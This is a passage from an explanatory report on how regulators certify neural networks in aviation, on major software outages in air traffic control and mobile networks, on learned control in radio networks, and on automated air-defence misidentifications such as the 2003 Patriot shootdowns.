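| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands the aircraft after the pilot collapses |

Besides the level, EASA considers how severe a failure would be, as it does for other software, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It needs both criteria because failures at the same level can differ in severity. A runway outline is a convenience on a clear day, when the pilot can see the runway, but in fog the pilot may have nothing to check it against.

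EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". The FAA objects to that sort of language. Its roadmap describes AI as a tool that can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and it avoids references to "trust" in AI. The FAA is concerned that pilots who think of a program as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a colleague would, and that a company may find it easier to blame the program for its designers' mistakes.

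### One runway, from requirement to cockpit

EASA developed much of its approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft. Their first joint study, published in March 2020, used visual landing guidance as its example, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. Visual landing guidance is also one of the worked examples in EASA's 2024 guidance.

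Suppose a company wants to build the Level 1 version, the runway outline. A camera looks ahead, a network finds the runway's four corners in the image, and ordinary code draws the outline. (The numbers below are invented.)

Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's guidance adds a second V for learning, which makes a W:

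1. Write requirements for the network, including the conditions in which it has to work.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Choose a type of network and train it.
4. Verify the trained network. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Verify the converted version.
7. Have someone independent check the data and the training, then test the whole system against its requirements.

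The conditions in step 1 are the operational design domain. For the runway network, they might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, a paved runway and a distance of 500 metres to 5 km. A pilot and an engineer can agree on this list, even though nobody can write down which pixels make up a runway. They also have to decide what the system does outside these conditions. In this example, it could remove the outline.

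The list then determines what data the company needs. Suppose the list divides the domain into 6 bands of distance, 4 heights of the sun, 4 kinds of weather, 5 runway surfaces and 3 positions relative to the centre line. That gives 1,440 combinations. A collection of 100,000 images averages about 69 per combination, but if the test pilots mostly flew on fine days, some combinations will have none. Anyone can find those gaps by counting, which is easier than searching for them in the parameters. But counting won't reveal a condition that nobody put on the list, such as a straight road beside the runway.

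EASA wants data to be complete, covering every relevant condition, and representative, including each condition about as often as the aircraft will encounter it. One small dataset can't fully do both, because a network needs more images of a rare condition to learn it than a representative dataset of that size would contain.

The 100,000 images might also come from only about 83 approaches, because a camera that takes 10 images a second produces 1,200 during a two-minute approach. Neighbouring images are almost identical, so if the company splits them at random between training and testing, it will test the network on near-copies of its training images. It should instead keep all the images from some airports out of the training data and use those for testing.

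In step 4 the company has to show that the network generalises, meaning that it performs well on new images from the same domain, and that small changes to an image do not greatly change its output. A network that misplaces the runway in one image out of 100 may still get many images in a row wrong, because low sun on a wet runway affects every image in the approach. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, the company can't treat the errors as independent.

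Steps 5 and 6 are closer to ordinary avionics work. The aircraft's computer may store numbers less precisely than the machines used for training, so the converted network can give slightly different answers and the company has to test it again. The FAA makes a similar division, treating the trained network as a mathematical function that needs new kinds of evidence and the code that runs it as "entirely traditional".

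None of this lets the company trace the requirement to the network's parameters. Instead, the company traces the requirement to a list of conditions, the conditions to data, and the data to test results. It then argues statistically that because the network worked on fresh examples from the whole domain, it will probably work on the next approach. The strength of that argument depends on the quality of the list.

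### Explanations for the crew and for investigators

EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. The first is for the crew during the flight. A pilot on final approach needs to know at once if the system can no longer detect the runway or has left its operational design domain, but has no use for a heat map of the pixels that most influenced its output. EASA wants the amount of detail to suit the situation, and notes that people may rely on such a system too much or too little.

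The second kind is for engineers, regulators and investigators, who have more time. For the runway display, a useful record would include the camera images, the corners the network found and the exact software version. Investigators could then replay the approach with altered images, but, as after the Tempe crash, they might still not learn why the network made its mistake.

### The state of the rules

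EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and components trained by supervised learning or by unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. They would not cover an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning.

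A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, will connect these specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 of them, from aircraft design and air traffic control to drones and ground handling. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had neither answered them nor issued the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

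Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a draft in June that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, systems based on explicit logic, and Level 3, which includes flights with no human user present.

The joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to do for learned components some of what DO-178 does for code. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and the engineering association SAE International set up the committee in 2019. The committee first produced a study of why engineers could not rely on the existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) released the draft standard for comment in August 2025 and aimed to publish the final version in June 2026, but they do not appear to have announced its publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of June 2027 for the supporting information and for a study of what the standard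 would need before it could cover reinforcement learning.

The FAA has agreed criteria with each applicant separately, in an "issue paper", and plans to generalise once it has seen enough projects. Its roadmap scheduled the first position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. At the end of September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject, though the FAA may have been working on some internally.

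The National Academies committee, which reported in 2025, thought the different priorities of machine learning and safety engineering were a more basic problem than missing documents. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to improve average performance on a shared test, while safety engineers focus on rare events with terrible consequences. If a network improved from 98% to 99% accuracy, machine-learning researchers would consider it an excellent result, because its errors had halved. A safety engineer would ask what the remaining errors have in common and whether the aircraft could survive them. The committee called for engineers trained in both fields and for research that combines the two approaches, including better ways to detect unfamiliar inputs and to design systems that tolerate a network's mistakes.

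### What regulators have approved

In October 2025 the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. In July 2026 *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, described safety-critical use as a step manufacturers still had to take. No approval appears to have followed by early December 2026.

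Daedalean's traffic detector, which finds other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot, has come closest to approval, as far as public reports show. The company is seeking approval from EASA and the FAA at level C, for software whose failure would have "major" effects. The schedule has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean once planned to have approval in 2023 and to move up to level B in 2024 with a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. By June 2025 the detector had passed two of four audits and the company expected approval by the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later mentioned early 2026 as a possibility.

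Another candidate is a system that warns pilots when they are about to run off the end of a runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected it to come before traffic detection.

The FAA's roadmap describes the risk models in the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems as a product of machine learning. By that description, aviation's standards already include machine learning. But engineers can check the ACAS X lookup table entry by entry, so its approval is little evidence of whether regulators could approve a network that interprets a camera image.

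### How critical a function should a network perform?

Almost everyone in this debate wants to use neural networks in less critical functions first. They disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to start now, and about whether experience with those functions will ever justify using networks in the most critical ones.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, concludes that safety-critical use requires significant advances in assurance and certification. The research ended in September 2024, so the report does not cover the next two years of progress in verification tools. But those tools still work best on small networks with a few numerical inputs, and a runway detector uses a larger network with many more inputs.

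People who favour limited use now would rather judge a component by its function than by its technology. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes an industry panel at which a speaker named Ford argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on the system's safety. On this view, a pilot doesn't care whether the feature contains a neural network. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri that the company locks its network after training, which makes the system deterministic. Locking prevents the network from changing in flight, but it can still be wrong about an image that wasn't in its training data.

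Traffic detection is a good case for their argument. Suppose a pilot working alone fails to see 40 out of 100 approaching aircraft, and the detector misses 10. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 4. If the pilot then comes to rely on the detector, looks out less and misses 80, together they miss 8. Even if the pilot stopped looking, they would miss only 10. As long as the detector misses fewer aircraft than the pilot did before, and false alarms don't cause too much distraction, the pilot is better off.

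The same reasoning doesn't work for the runway outline. A detector that misses an aircraft leaves the pilot without a warning, but an outline in the wrong place gives the pilot false information, as the faulty sensors on the 737 MAX did. Engineers can reduce that danger by having the system compare the outline with the aircraft's satellite position and remove the outline if the two disagree. *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a regulatory notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, says more generally that a conventional safety monitor can make the AI component less critical.

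The FAA hopes to use experience at low levels of criticality to develop methods for higher ones. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical networks within three to five years. But experience alone won't provide enough evidence for the most critical functions. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs three billion failure-free hours, and 1,000 light aircraft each flying 200 hours a year with a traffic detector would take 15,000 years to complete them.

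Hand-written software at level A has never met that test either, so supporters of learned components can reasonably ask why a network should have to meet it. The best answer is that DO-178 has decades of service behind it and reviewers can read the code. The W-shaped process has neither advantage yet. It could build a service record if regulators approve some products and then publish how often the data checks and tests missed a fault that later turned up in service.

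A monitor might allow networks into more critical functions sooner, but the FAA's roadmap raises the question of why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time. The network is worth using for the runway display because the backup there is a blank screen, which is safe but doesn't help anyone land. But if the pilot has collapsed and the network is landing the aircraft, a blank screen is no use. The backup would have to find the runway too if the airport has no radio landing aids and satellite navigation is not accurate enough.

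## 2023 to 2025: Ordinary software stops air traffic and phone networks as learned control arrives

While aviation regulators were drafting rules for neural networks, conventional software kept failing in systems that had relied on it for decades. Between August 2023 and November 2025, these failures delayed flights across the UK, cut off every customer of a large American mobile network, blocked emergency calls in Australia and forced airlines to modify thousands of Airbus aircraft. Over the same period, mobile operators were giving learned components control over parts of their networks, partly hoping to prevent such failures.

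### Two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, the computer that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied with international rules, but within about 20 seconds the computer and its backup had both taken themselves out of service, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA.

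A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named points along the route. A European system adds more waypoints to each plan before sending it to NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control. NATS's software then works out where the aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace, so that it can show controllers the right part of the route. It found the entry point for this flight without trouble. For the exit point, it accepted only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan, and tried three:

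1. SITET, which it rejected because the European system had added it.
2. ETRAT, which it rejected for the same reason.
3. DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France, which it accepted because the original plan also contained DVL.

But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It treated this as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected itself to avoid sending false information to controllers. The backup then received the same plan and disconnected too. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software, so this was a common-mode failure.

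Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the computer handled about 800 in a busy hour. Controllers already had data for the next four hours, so NATS had time to reduce traffic safely. When restrictions were tightest, NATS allowed 30 flights an hour.

Restarting the computer didn't help, because the system that sent it flight plans kept each plan at the front of a queue until the computer confirmed it had been processed. No confirmation came, so after every restart the computer received the same plan and shut down again. The engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home because of the holiday, and reached the site more than three hours after the failure. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until four hours had passed. The manufacturer's engineers then found the solution in about half an hour. Automatic processing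 resumed just under six hours after the failure, and NATS lifted the last restrictions that evening. The CAA panel estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

NATS and the manufacturer argued that nobody could reasonably have found the fault in advance, because the system had processed over 15 million plans without receiving this combination. By the formula for failure-free testing, though, 15 million successes rule out only failure rates above one in 5 million. If the system took about five years to process those plans, its record would still be consistent with a failure about every 20 months.

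Engineers also had a better chance of finding the fault than that figure suggests. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the programmers left out the necessary logic and no test revealed this. In 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version had a separate check that would have passed this plan to a person and continued processing the others. The manufacturer had dropped the check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had never known it was there. DO-178 would have required the manufacturer to trace the requirement about duplicates to code and a test, and the missing link would have been hard to overlook. But flight-plan software on the ground doesn't have to meet DO-178, and the regulator had audited neither version because it thought they were unlikely to create significant safety risks. The failure led to no reported safety incidents,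 so the regulator was right in that narrow sense.

Software that set a bad plan aside and continued would have avoided the shutdown. The manufacturer had not designed the system this way because later messages often amend earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt others. It agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the main system.

### AT&T disconnects its customers

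At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a piece of equipment to the company's mobile network during routine night maintenance. Another employee had configured it wrongly. The FCC, the US communications regulator, found in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) that neighbouring equipment lacked a control that should have stopped the error, and passed it further into the network. The network then entered "protect mode", an automatic response that shut down connections to keep the error from reaching other systems. This disconnected every phone in the country that was using the network, three minutes after the employee added the equipment.

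Engineers removed the new equipment within about two hours. By then, more than 125 million devices needed to register with the network again, and they all tried at once. A system that could register 10,000 devices a second would need about three and a half hours to handle them, and longer if rejected phones kept trying. The requests overloaded AT&T's system, and full service took at least 12 hours to return. Recovery had also caused further failures in the company's 1990 collapse, when switches coming back into service disabled their neighbours.

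The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to the emergency number 911. A phone that loses its own network can normally still call 911 through any tower in range, but this didn't work for phones that stayed attached to AT&T's towers. The outage also cut off FirstNet, the network that AT&T runs for police, fire and ambulance crews. AT&T restored FirstNet first, at about 5 a.m., but didn't start notifying FirstNet users of the outage until 53 minutes later. The Commerce Department OIG's *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024) concluded that the failure had put first responders' readiness at risk across the country.

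AT&T's rules required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody had. The second employee could still load it because AT&T had too few controls to ensure that someone had approved a change first. After the outage, the company adopted procedures that block maintenance work until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete. In less than 48 hours, it also scanned the network for other equipment that lacked the missing control and installed that control, which had been available before the outage.

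### Fourteen hours without emergency calls

In 2025 the Australian operator Optus asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades went well, but before the sixteenth, on 18 September, engineers locked a call gateway without first rerouting its traffic. For almost 14 hours, most people who dialled Triple Zero, the emergency number, on Optus in a large part of Australia could not get through.

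Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected through another gateway. But a phone has to register afresh for each emergency call. If the gateway doesn't respond, the phone has to select another gateway, an older radio technology or another company's network. TelSoc's *News and Events* reports that only 150 of 605 emergency call attempts connected, 84 of them through another part of Optus and 66 through its competitors.

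In a review commissioned by Optus, business executive Kerry Schott drew attention to a timer that controlled how long a phone kept trying. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because one model of Google phone had trouble calling Triple Zero again after a failed call. Other Australian networks used 150 to 600 seconds. During the outage, the shorter setting probably made emergency calls less likely to reach another network. Some phones also wasted time searching for 3G networks, which Australian operators had shut down. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quotes Schott suggesting that a system designed for 2G and 3G had not kept up with newer networks and phones.

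Manekar and Lahiri (2025) report in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* that two of the failed calls ended in deaths. techpartner.news' *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony* says the outage may have caused four deaths. It is hard to establish how many of those people would have survived if their calls had connected.

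Optus missed several warnings. Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had set them off. Nobody noticed that a check after the work showed call failures rising. Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. Five customers phoned and correctly described the problem, but the call-centre script gave staff no way to pass on their reports. Optus tested the emergency number only after an ambulance service contacted the company, more than 13 hours after the gateway was locked. Service returned minutes after Nokia unlocked the gateway.

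Schott's review found at least ten mistakes and attributed them to "a lack of care about a critical service" and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), by a software engineer who writes about outages, objects that this explains very little. Three reviewers had approved the written procedure for the night's work, and the engineers followed it exactly. But the procedure, from 2022, was wrong because it did not include moving the traffic first. Earlier upgrades of the same kind had not involved locking the gateway. An engineer who had doubts about the plan added that step "to err on the side of caution".

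The critic slightly overstates the case in saying that none of the ten mistakes involved ignoring a process. Some engineers had skipped planning meetings, and Nokia followed an old procedure even though it had used a newer one at the same site weeks earlier. But the reviewers could not determine why Nokia chose the old procedure, and until someone does, telling engineers to take more care is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

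In July 2026 the Australian regulator took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. ACMA (2026) said one reason for suing was that the outage came so soon after one in November 2023 that also affected emergency calls. Optus companies had paid more than A$12 million in penalties over the 2023 outage.

### Six thousand aircraft in a weekend

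On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft soon levelled off, but at least 15 people went to hospital after the crew diverted to Tampa.

Airbus suspected one of the elevator aileron computers, which control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers, and that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, might need a change. EASA ordered airlines to make the change before the next passenger flight.

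Radiation can corrupt data because a computer's memory stores each binary digit as a tiny electric charge, which a single energetic particle can alter. If the memory holds an elevator angle of 2 degrees as 00000010 and a particle flips the second digit, the angle becomes 01000010, or 66 degrees. Engineers cannot keep such particles out of an aircraft, so they design its computers to store extra digits that reveal a flip, repeat calculations and reject values that change impossibly fast. These protections have to work whether the particle comes from the Sun or from farther away, as some space-weather researchers suspected it did on 30 October, when they doubted that the fairly quiet Sun was responsible.

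Most of the aircraft needed only the previous version of the software reinstalled, which took a few hours. Airbus did not explain in its announcement how the newer version had made the computers more vulnerable. Some aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting by 1 December.

A stray particle affects one computer at a time, so it was never likely to push thousands of aircraft into a dive together. But the aircraft shared a software version, and once Airbus suspected that version, airlines had to ground all of them at once. Sharing one version also let airlines fix most of the fleet in a weekend.

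### Changes to working systems

Two of these failures began during planned work on a network, and the A320 problem was in an updated version of its software. Only an unusual flight plan could trigger the UK's fault, but the software that failed had also been rewritten. After the AT&T outage, the FCC told the whole industry in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024) that changes to live networks had been a cause of recent outages. Most of the practices it recommended, such as testing a change afterwards and having a plan to undo it, had been in place for a decade or more.

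They did not prevent a similar failure at Telstra, Australia's largest operator, on 8 July 2026. According to Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026), engineers replaced part of a device that supplies the network's time. When the device restarted, its GPS card began sending out a date in 2006. Equipment on the network proves its identity with digital certificates, which are valid only between two dates. The certificates were not yet valid on the false date, so machines began rejecting each other's connections. The card probably sent that year because GPS satellites broadcast the week as a ten-digit binary number that starts again from zero every 1,024 weeks. A card that lost track of the restarts would turn July 2026 into November 2006. The supplier had called for an update to the card's software in bulletins sent out before the outage.

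The fault spread as people woke up and used their phones. Vicki Brady, the company's chief executive, said in her opening statement to the Triple Zero Senate Inquiry that the company's early test calls to Triple Zero had succeeded. The outage went on to disrupt emergency calls, card payments and trains, according to techpartner.news.

Backups did not help much in any of these cases. The UK's backup ran the same code as the main system. Optus had other gateways, which worked for ordinary calls but not reliably for emergency ones. Each A320 has two elevator aileron computers, which run the same software. Different backup software would have helped in the UK. NATS uses it for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but said the cost of developing and approving a second program was the main obstacle to using it for flight plans.

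A caller in Perth had little chance of knowing that reaching an ambulance depended on a gateway, a timer and the software in their phone. *Triple Zero service outage* (2025), a submission by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, which is responsible for the service, lists mobile companies, call handlers, state emergency services and regulators that have to work together, and warns that a failure at any point could prevent people from getting help. Even Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, saw nothing unusual on its dashboards, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The 66 calls from Optus customers that reached Telstra or another network, spread over 14 hours and several states, were too few to notice.

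### What learned components control in a mobile network

None of the official accounts of these outages blames a learned component. Mobile networks have nevertheless begun to use them for several jobs:

- **Power.** A program predicts how busy each cell, the area served by one antenna, will be. It turns transmitters down or off when few people need them.
- **Handover.** As a phone moves, a program decides when to pass it to another cell.
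- **Routing.** A program chooses paths for traffic so that no link becomes overloaded.
- **Fault repair.** A program groups related alarms, suggests a cause and may restart or reconfigure equipment.

Handover, in which a network passes a phone from one cell to another, shows why operators want learned control. A conventional rule might hand over a phone once a neighbouring cell's signal has been 3 decibels stronger for 0.16 seconds. Phones bounce back and forth between cells if engineers set these numbers too low, and calls drop before the handover if they set them too high. The best values differ between a motorway and a shopping street, and a network has thousands of cells to tune. A learned component can instead use a phone's recent signal measurements to predict which cell will serve it best a second later.

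Many of these programs run on a RAN intelligent controller. The radio access network (RAN) is the part of the network that connects phones to the operator's equipment. The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers founded in 2018, writes the specifications for two kinds of controller. One runs programs called xApps, which make decisions that take between 10 milliseconds and a second, such as when to hand a phone over from one cell to another. The other runs rApps, which make slower decisions, such as when to switch off a cell. Operators can buy these apps from different companies, and the controller runs hand-written and learned apps in the same way.

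TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, grades networks by how much they do without people:

| Level | Name | What the network does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Nothing beyond reporting its condition |
| 1 | Assisted | Repeats tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Runs some functions without help, under limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | Also adapts to changes within some parts of the network |
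| 4 | High | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts |
| 5 | Full | Runs all services under all conditions |

In 2025 most operators rated themselves at about level 2 or 3. Some, especially in China, were aiming for level 4 or claimed to have reached it for particular tasks. A single rating can hide large differences between tasks, because a network may repair faults at level 4 while people still plan its upgrades by hand.

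### When two sensible programs disagree

Apps from different companies can work against each other even if each does its own job well. Suppose two neighbouring cells can each carry 100 units of traffic, and cell A is carrying 65 and cell B 25. An energy-saving app switches off any cell carrying less than 30, so it switches off B, and A now carries all 90. A second app relieves any cell carrying more than 80 by switching on its neighbour, so it switches B back on and the traffic returns to 65 and 25. The first app then switches B off again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, and each time B switches off, its phones have to move to A.

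An engineer who can read both rules can find this conflict by comparing the thresholds, and prevent it by making the first app check whether A has room. If both apps are neural networks, they have no thresholds to compare, so the engineer has to run them together and hope the test includes the conditions in which they clash.

In 2025, Pietro Brach del Prever and colleagues, at Northeastern University in Boston and elsewhere, published PACIFISTA, a system that does this before apps go into service. It runs each app in a test environment, builds a statistical profile of its behavior and estimates how badly it would conflict with others. In experiments on a radio-network emulator, users lost up to 16% of their data speed even when two apps had similar goals. Apps with opposing goals made the network unstable and reduced performance by up to 30%. These losses would annoy customers, but they are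 much milder than an outage. The accuracy of the profiles depends on how closely the test conditions match those in a live network.

Manipulated inputs can do more damage. In 2024 Azuka Chiejina and colleagues built a small working network with an app that used a neural network to detect radio interference. On the same controller, they installed a malicious app that made small changes to the measurements in a shared database. The detector lost up to 100% of its accuracy when it worked from images of the radio signal, and up to 96% when it worked from performance figures. The network's performance also fell, because the network relied on the detector to decide how to transmit. A training method designed to resist such changes restored accuracy to as much as 98%.

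The attack required a hostile program on the operator's own controller, and an attacker with that much access could also disrupt hand-written apps, for instance by falsifying the measurements their fixed rules use. But the changes that mislead a neural network can be much smaller, so an operator checking the database for implausible values may miss them.

### Would learned control have prevented the outages?

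Operators argue that modern networks have too many settings for people to manage, and that much of the danger comes from changing them by hand. Software can check every change, notice a fault overnight and reverse the change before customers wake up. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent that looks for problems in the radio network and is meant to correct them. The published evidence that such automation reduces outages comes mostly from operators and their suppliers, who have an interest in the result, and rarely includes a comparison with similar networks managed by hand.

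A simple rule might have been enough to detect the Optus outage, the best case for faster detection. The 605 emergency call attempts averaged 43 an hour, so ten would take about 14 minutes, or longer at night. Three quarters of the 605 failed. If one attempt in 20 normally fails, the chance of seven or more failures in ten is less than one in ten million. A hand-written alarm that counted failures by state could have alerted staff early with hardly any false alarms. Blocking any change that nobody had reviewed was a similarly simple remedy for AT&T's outage.

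Learning is more useful where nobody can say in advance what normal looks like. Traffic in a cell beside a stadium depends on the day, the hour and the match, so a fixed limit would either miss faults or raise constant false alarms. Even then, a program can learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Suppose an operator has records of 1,000 alarms during maintenance, of which 990 were harmless. A program trained on them could make the same mistake as Nokia's engineers and dismiss every alarm during maintenance. It would be right 99% of the time but miss all ten real faults.

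If a learned controller in the radio network simply crashed, phones should stay connected, because the O-RAN specifications require base stations to keep working on their own when they lose contact with the faster controller. A controller that keeps running and sends valid but harmful commands is harder to guard against. Limiting how many cells an app may switch off at once would contain some of that damage, as would trying each new version in one town first. AT&T's faulty equipment affected all 50 states within three minutes, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

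## 2003 to 2026: Weapons that fire on a computer's classification

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so air defences use computers to classify radar contacts and, in some modes, to fire at them.

Three American systems work in broadly the same way. Patriot fires missiles from the ground, Aegis controls the missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range. The radar joins repeated detections of an object into a track. A computer compares the track's speed, height and direction with stored criteria and decides whether the object is a threat. Patriot and Aegis can also send a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The next step depends on the mode:

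| System | When a person approves each shot | When the computer fires |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | The computer labels tracks and recommends targets, and the operator orders the launch | The computer launches at tracks that meet its criteria unless the operator stops it |
| Aegis | The computer prepares the shot and the crew approves it | The computer fires at tracks that match rules the officers set beforehand, and the crew can stop it |
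| Phalanx | The gun follows the target until the operator gives permission to fire | The gun searches, tracks and fires, and the crew can stop it |

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on these modes. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a weapon can be autonomous without any learned components, as Phalanx has been since about 1980.

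### Two aircraft in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and could have destroyed the Patriot battery.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria for this label were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those that Iraq was known to have. The real criteria are not public, but a rule of this kind might look like this:

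```
if speed > 200 and descending and heading_here and not iff_reply:
    label = "anti-radiation missile"
```

If speed is measured in metres per second, a jet descending towards a runway behind the battery meets the first three conditions. Only the IFF reply distinguishes it from a missile.

The Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning. The aircraft should also have been able to answer a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about nearby air traffic.

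The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence and launched. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). This time the computer had labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both cases and said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

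A person ordered the launch against the Tornado, so requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake. Patriot crews see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who has only the icon to go on cannot independently check the computer's classification.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused any damage or casualties among coalition forces. (In 1991, by contrast, a clock error had stopped a Patriot battery from tracking the Scud that killed 28 soldiers.)

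But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each missile. If the computer labeled every real missile correctly and mislabeled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce nine correct missile labels and about four wrong ones. If it mislabeled one flight in 1,000, about 41 of its 50 missile labels would be wrong, even though it would have labeled about 99.9% of the flights correctly. The proportion of missile labels that are wrong depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying as well as on the software, and a crew that has learned to trust the labels will rarely question them.

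The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Operators would also need different training to take on more control. According to a US Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

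More human control slows the response. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, a crew that spends ten seconds on each can deal with only six. These systems therefore have modes with more and less human control, and somebody has to choose the right one before the attack.

People had written Patriot's criteria, so investigators could identify the ones that were too broad and recommend narrower ones. An engineer who had read the original criteria beforehand and knew the local landing procedure could have predicted the mistake.

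### Recognising targets in images

Systems that find tanks and other targets in images use neural networks instead of hand-written criteria. Some flag possible targets for analysts. Others guide a drone over the last stretch to a target that an operator has picked, which is useful when jamming has cut the radio link.

More recent systems add language models. In Good Morning America (2026), an expert named Allen said a military image-recognition program in about 2019 might have reported 20 people in a photo. A current system can add that none of them were there the day before and that they are standing near a particular kind of vehicle. The added detail gives analysts more context, but they also have more statements to check.

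In war, an enemy can use camouflage and decoys to create distribution shift on purpose, and can also search for adversarial examples.

Armed forces publish few error rates. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are too old to indicate how well current systems perform, but the drop in snow shows that an average can hide much worse performance in particular conditions.

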